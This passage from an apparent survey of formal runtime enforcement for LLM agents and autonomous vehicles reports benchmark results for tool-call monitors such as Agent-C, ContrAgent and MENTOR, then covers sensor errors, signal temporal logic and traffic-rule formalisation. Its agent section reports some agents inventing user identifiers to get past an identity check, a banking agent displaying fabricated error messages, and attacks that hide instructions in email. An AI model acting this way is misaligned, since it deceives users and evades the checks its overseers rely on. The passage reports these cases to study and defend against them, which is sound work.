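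Agent-C and the systems described below constrain an already trained model. They block, replace or steer its calls without changing the model, so they belong to the "trained freely, shielded in use" regime in the previous section.

### How well the tool-call rules worked

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

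| Model and setting | Kept the rules: alone | Kept the rules: with Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules: alone | Completed the task within the rules: with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
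| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of cases without Agent-C and in none with it.

The 100% figures are expected, because Agent-C allows a call only after the solver approves it. They show that Agent-C enforces its formal rules, but not that those rules capture the whole written policy. The task results are more informative. The weakest of these models improved the most, apparently because Agent-C steered it towards a permitted call instead of just stopping it. The checks made ordinary tasks take 44% longer with Qwen3-32B.

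ContrAgent, the system of Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, uses LTL on finite traces and compiles each rule into automata. Each rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For example, if a policy service provides valid authorisations, the agent must not issue a refund above the authorised amount. ContrAgent can therefore report whether the agent broke its guarantee or its surroundings failed to meet the assumption.

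The researchers tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service domains. Some tasks are allowed by the company's procedures and others are forbidden.

| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly refused | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedures added to the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
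| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the judge prevented most violations, but they also stopped many allowed tasks. With a weaker model, the prompt's safety rate fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%.

Blocking a call can also leave an agent stuck repeating it. The system in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests what to do next. For example, if a travel agent tries to book a flight before checking the distance, the system blocks the booking and proposes the distance check. To find these steps, it turns the rules into a game like the one used to compute a classical shield, and marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress. It also stops the agent from finishing while a required booking is missing, up to a preset number of calls.

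Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded in all five attempts at a task. MENTOR raised this rate from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks, the rate was 23% without MENTOR and 26% with it, a difference within the margin of error.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) found much less benefit with two smaller models, also on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Enforcement blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, they found a permitted way forward at most 21% of the time. They also invented user identifiers to get past the identity check. A rule like Agent-C's, which requires an identifier returned by the lookup tool, would probably have stopped this. The studies used different models and enforcement methods, so they don't show which difference mattered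 most.

### Where tool-call rules fall short

Somebody has to translate a company's written policy into formal rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 do this for the retail tasks, and the results with Qwen3-8B matched those with handwritten rules. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark in which language models translated instructions into a formal planning language, and only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning.

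An attacker can also manipulate the agent through the text it reads, for example by hiding instructions in an email. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo replayed recorded attacks on 22 models and found that ContrAgent's rules would have cut the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, though a replay can't show what an agent would have done after a call was blocked. Most of the attacks that got through involved no harmful tool call, so a rule about calls could not catch them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) adds that rules about past events depend on a trace that may itself contain text written by the attacker. The monitor therefore needs a reliable record of where each piece of information came from.

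Rules on actions also leave the agent free to say something false. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) describe a deployment test in which a banking agent based on GPT-4o, an older model, displayed invented error messages when a user threatened it. They then ran experiments in which an automaton blocked the customer's request and further instructions ruled out honest explanations. The agent invented technical problems in six of eight long conversations under these conditions, and in none of the conversations where it could still give an honest answer.

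The deployment test is the only one of these results from outside a benchmark or controlled experiment, and it consists of a single conversation. The results so far for systems that enforce temporal rules come from simulated customers, benchmark tasks and recorded traces.

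## Does satisfying the formula make the agent safe?

A car can satisfy G(not collision) and still hit something. The formula applies to labels that software computes from sensor readings at separate moments, so an unlabeled collision doesn't violate it. A car can also satisfy the formula by never moving, or violate it because another driver ran into the car. Designers have remedies for each problem, but the remedies have limits.

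### When the label is wrong

Suppose a car's camera system misses 1% of obstacles, and the labelling function reports "collision" when the car overlaps an obstacle that the system has detected. If the car hits an obstacle the system missed, the label stays empty and the monitor's verdict remains "inconclusive", as it would after a safe drive. A shield that uses the same cameras would have treated the road as clear, and its safety proof covers only the obstacles that the cameras detect.

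A separate contact sensor in the bumper would detect most of these collisions. If it also misses 1% of collisions, and its errors are independent of the cameras' errors, both would miss only one collision in 10,000. Another camera would help less, because cameras in the same fog tend to fail together.

False alarms also matter, because a single one puts the monitor in its Violated state for the rest of the run.

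According to *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), the vast majority of work that combines deep reinforcement learning with LTL or reward machines (automata that generate the reward) ignores labelling errors. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), Parac, Nodari and colleagues use probabilities instead of treating labels as certain. For example, suppose a detector catches 99% of obstacles, gives a false alarm in 1% of steps without one, and meets an obstacle in one step out of 1,000. After an alarm, the probability of an obstacle is only about 9%. The software uses such probabilities to estimate which state the automaton is in. Agents trained this way earned about as much reward as agents with handwritten automata, but the tasks did not test whether the method enforces a safety rule.

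Shields can allow for detection errors too. The shield for an inexact distance sensor in the previous section relied on a maximum error of one cell, but a neural network that estimates position from images has no such maximum. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, in which the network outputs a set of possible positions. The method uses images with known positions to adjust the size of these sets, so that a set contains the true position with a chosen probability, such as 99%. As with the distance sensor, the shield allows an action only if it is safe from every position in the set. In a case study of aircraft taxiing, an agent with this shield was less likely to reach an unsafe state than one whose shield assumed perfect perception.

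The 99% applies only to images like those used for the adjustment, so it may not hold when it first snows. Even on familiar images, one set in 100 may omit the true position. At ten images per second, that is once every ten seconds on average. A large set can also leave the shield with no action that is safe from every position in it.

### Contact between two time steps

A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and records a label every 0.1 seconds moves 2 metres between labels. It can clip a wire between two labels and still produce a trace that satisfies G(not contact).

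A safety margin prevents this. Every point on the drone's path is within 1 metre of a position where the software recorded a label. If the drone is more than 1 metre from every fixed obstacle at each of those positions, it can't have touched one between them. If the distance sensor can be off by 0.5 metres, the margin has to be 1.5 metres.

Each further source of error widens the margin and restricts where the drone can fly. With a margin of 1.5 metres on each side, it can no longer fly through a 3-metre gap. Moving obstacles require a still larger margin, and the designer has to know how fast they can move.

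### Measuring how nearly a rule was broken

With a yes-or-no label, a drone that passes a wire at 1.4 metres gets the same verdict as one that hits it. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the measurements in the formula and states times in seconds. The rule

G[0, 60](distance > 1.5)

requires the distance to stay above 1.5 metres for the next 60 seconds. Besides a verdict, STL gives a number called robustness, which is positive if the run keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. Software calculates it from the parts of the formula:

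- For "distance > 1.5", it is the distance minus 1.5.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger.
- G takes the smallest value in the time interval, and F the largest.

| Closest approach | Robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | +2.5 | Kept |
| 1.6 m | +0.1 | Kept |
| 1.4 m | −0.1 | Broken |
| 0 m | −1.5 | Broken |

If every reading were 0.2 metres too high, the second run would actually have broken the rule, while the first would still have kept it. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied the idea to agents that don't know how their system moves. With a graded score, such an agent can learn that narrowly avoiding a violation was worse than avoiding it by a wide margin.

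The robustness score for G depends only on the worst moment, so a drone that dips to 1.4 metres for an instant scores the same as one that stays there for a minute. In a rule such as "distance > 1.5 and speed < 20", the score is the smaller of two margins, one in metres and the other in metres per second, so the designer has to decide how to compare them. If the sensors never detect the wire, the drone may hit it while its score is still high and positive.

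### Keeping the rule by standing still

A parked car satisfies G(not collision) if no other vehicle hits it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) looks for controllers that stay safe despite detection errors and explicitly excludes the solution "always brake and stop".

The designer can exclude it with a progress requirement, which needs a deadline to be monitorable. For example, F[0, 1800] destination requires the car to arrive within half an hour, but a traffic jam can make that impossible.

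German motorway law is a more practical model. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, translates parts of it into metric temporal logic, which adds time intervals to LTL. One rule forbids a car to impede traffic by driving too slowly. With the paper's settings, a car on a clear road without a speed limit must drive faster than about 78 km/h. Another rule forbids stopping, even on the shoulder, unless the car is in congestion or the vehicle ahead is standing still.

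Progress rules can conflict with safety. The formula that restricts stopping has no exception for a breakdown, so a car that pulls over with failed brakes violates it, as does a shield that stops the car as a fallback. One remedy is to relax the less important rules when the car can't satisfy them all, though someone still has to rank them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) traces this approach to earlier work on "least violating" control.

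A run in which p never occurs also trivially satisfies any rule of the form G(p implies q). When Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas on recorded traffic, every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, U-turns and reversing, and clearing a lane for emergency vehicles. The recordings didn't contain the situations these rules cover, so the result shows only that the formulas raised no false alarms.

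### When another driver causes the crash

No policy can guarantee G(not collision) on a public road, because another driver can hit even a parked car. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, the winning region is empty, so no shield exists.

The usual remedy is to add an assumption about other road users. The rule becomes "if no other vehicle brakes harder than 10.5 m/s², there is no collision". If a truck ahead hits a bridge pillar and stops almost at once, the assumption is false, and the car may crash into the truck and still satisfy the formula. An agent could learn to satisfy the rule by forcing another driver to brake harder than the limit, so the designer should choose assumptions that the agent can't influence.

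Responsibility rules change the requirement from "never be in a collision" to "never cause one". The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that it has no legal basis because it does not derive from national law. A court could therefore still find a car that followed it at fault. A rule that only forbids causing crashes would also let a car take its right of way even when yielding would avoid a collision. Preventing that requires a separate duty to avoid crashes regardless of who is at fault.

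### Refining one traffic rule

German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, point out that traffic rules use vague concepts such as "safe distance", while a car's behaviour consists of positions, speeds and accelerations. The first step is therefore to define the distance. Maierhofer and colleagues use

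d_safe = v²/(2a) − v₀²/(2a₀) + v·t.

Here v is the car's own speed, a is its hardest braking and t is its reaction time. For the vehicle ahead, v₀ is the speed and a₀ the hardest braking. The first term is the car's braking distance, the second is the other vehicle's, and the third is how far the car travels before it reacts. The rule then develops in three versions:

| Version | Formula | Remaining problem |
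|---|---|---|
| 1 | G(not collision) | Doesn't define a safe following distance |
| 2 | G(vehicle ahead in lane implies gap > d_safe) | A driver who cuts in puts the car in breach at once |
| 3 | G((vehicle ahead in lane and no cut-in by it began in the last 3 seconds) implies gap > d_safe) | Allows any gap for 3 seconds after a cut-in |

The third version is the published rule in simplified notation. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same rule, written in STL, with a learning agent.

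The exception is looser than intended. In words, the rule requires the car to recover a safe distance within 3 seconds. The formula doesn't check whether the car is trying to do so, so the car could speed up towards the other vehicle for 2.9 seconds without violating the formula. The exception can also restart. The software recognises a cut-in partly by whether the other vehicle is straddling two lanes and pointing towards the car's lane. If that vehicle keeps straddling the line and a noisy sensor reports its direction as changing back and forth, each change can count as a new cut-in and add another 3 seconds.

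The result also depends on the numbers in the definition. It uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and maximum braking of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. If both travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap is 11 metres. With a reaction time of 1 second, the gap grows to 32 metres. If worn tyres limit the car's braking to 7 m/s², the gap is 30 metres even with the 0.3-second reaction time.

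Maierhofer and colleagues tested more than 2,500 vehicles recorded on German motorways against traffic rules written as formulas. Only 63% always kept the required distance during the few seconds of recording, and 37% obeyed all the rules tested. The drivers may have broken the law, or the formulas may be stricter than the law intends; the data don't show which. Either way, an agent that strictly follows the rules will drive differently from most of the traffic around it.

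### Crash rates instead of "never"

The record of Waymo's robotaxis shows how a fleet's safety looks in practice, though it isn't evidence about LTL. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, so G(not collision) is false for the fleet as a whole, as it would be at ten times the crash rate, even though the fleet crashed far less often than people do.

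*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, reports more recent company figures covering more than 270 million miles. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that the software and vehicles keep changing, so data from past miles may not apply to the current cars.

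Sataua also describes a danger that a collision count misses. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. Six days later, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing this and another incident as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that the recent incidents involved no collisions or injuries. A monitor for G(not collision) would therefore have reported no violation. G(not closed_area) would have flagged the entry into the closure, but only if someone had thought to write it and the labelling function had detected the closure.

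### How often people write the formula they intended

A designer who writes "not collision" and forgets the G rules out a collision only at position 0. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that a missing G was the most common error when people translated English into LTL. Students in the main survey got 47% of these translations wrong, and researchers who already knew LTL got 28% wrong. Both groups did better translating LTL into English, with error rates of 23% and 15%.

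Checking someone else's formula is also hard. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people signal temporal logic formulas for a team of robots playing capture the flag. The participants had to judge whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. They chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. They tended to approve formulas and usually failed to spot those that allowed the team to lose. Participants who knew formal methods did better but were often overconfident. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference.

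Language models make similar mistakes. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements five times each. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. (Newer models may do better.)

One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, here called e and h. Only 17% of the translations were correct. A typical wrong answer, slightly shortened, was

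G((not e and not h) implies X override).

This requires the override to be available when neither condition holds, but doesn't forbid it when either does. The prohibition should be G((e or h) implies not override).

*LTLGuard* (2026) improved small language models' translations of requirements into formulas by checking the formulas' syntax and giving the models relevant examples. Ambiguous requirements still produced formulas that differed from the expected ones, so someone has to choose the intended meaning when a requirement has two reasonable ones.

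### Why write the rule down formally?

The best argument for formal rules is that people can find and dispute the assumptions in them. Anyone who thinks 0.3 seconds is too short a reaction time can find that number in the safe-distance rule and calculate the effect of changing it. An instruction to "keep a safe distance" contains no such number, and a neural network trained on examples of good driving may not store one in any single place.

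Maierhofer and colleagues list the assumptions behind their intersection rules, including that there are no pedestrians or cyclists and that the car has an unobstructed view. City officials can see from this list that the rules don't yet cover their streets. The stop-sign formula is also specific enough to criticise. It requires the car to stand still for 3 seconds within 1 metre of the line, so a driver who waits 1.5 metres back and then drives on breaks the rule.

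Siu and colleagues' results suggest that people can't reliably find such errors by reading a formula. Running it on examples is more promising. One trace in which e and "override" are both true reveals the error in the override formula, because the monitor reports no violation. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their intersection rules on handmade traffic scenes as well as recorded ones, since the recordings might not contain every situation. They also wrote each rule in precise ordinary language before translating it into logic, a step they had introduced so that lawyers could check the meaning without reading the formula.
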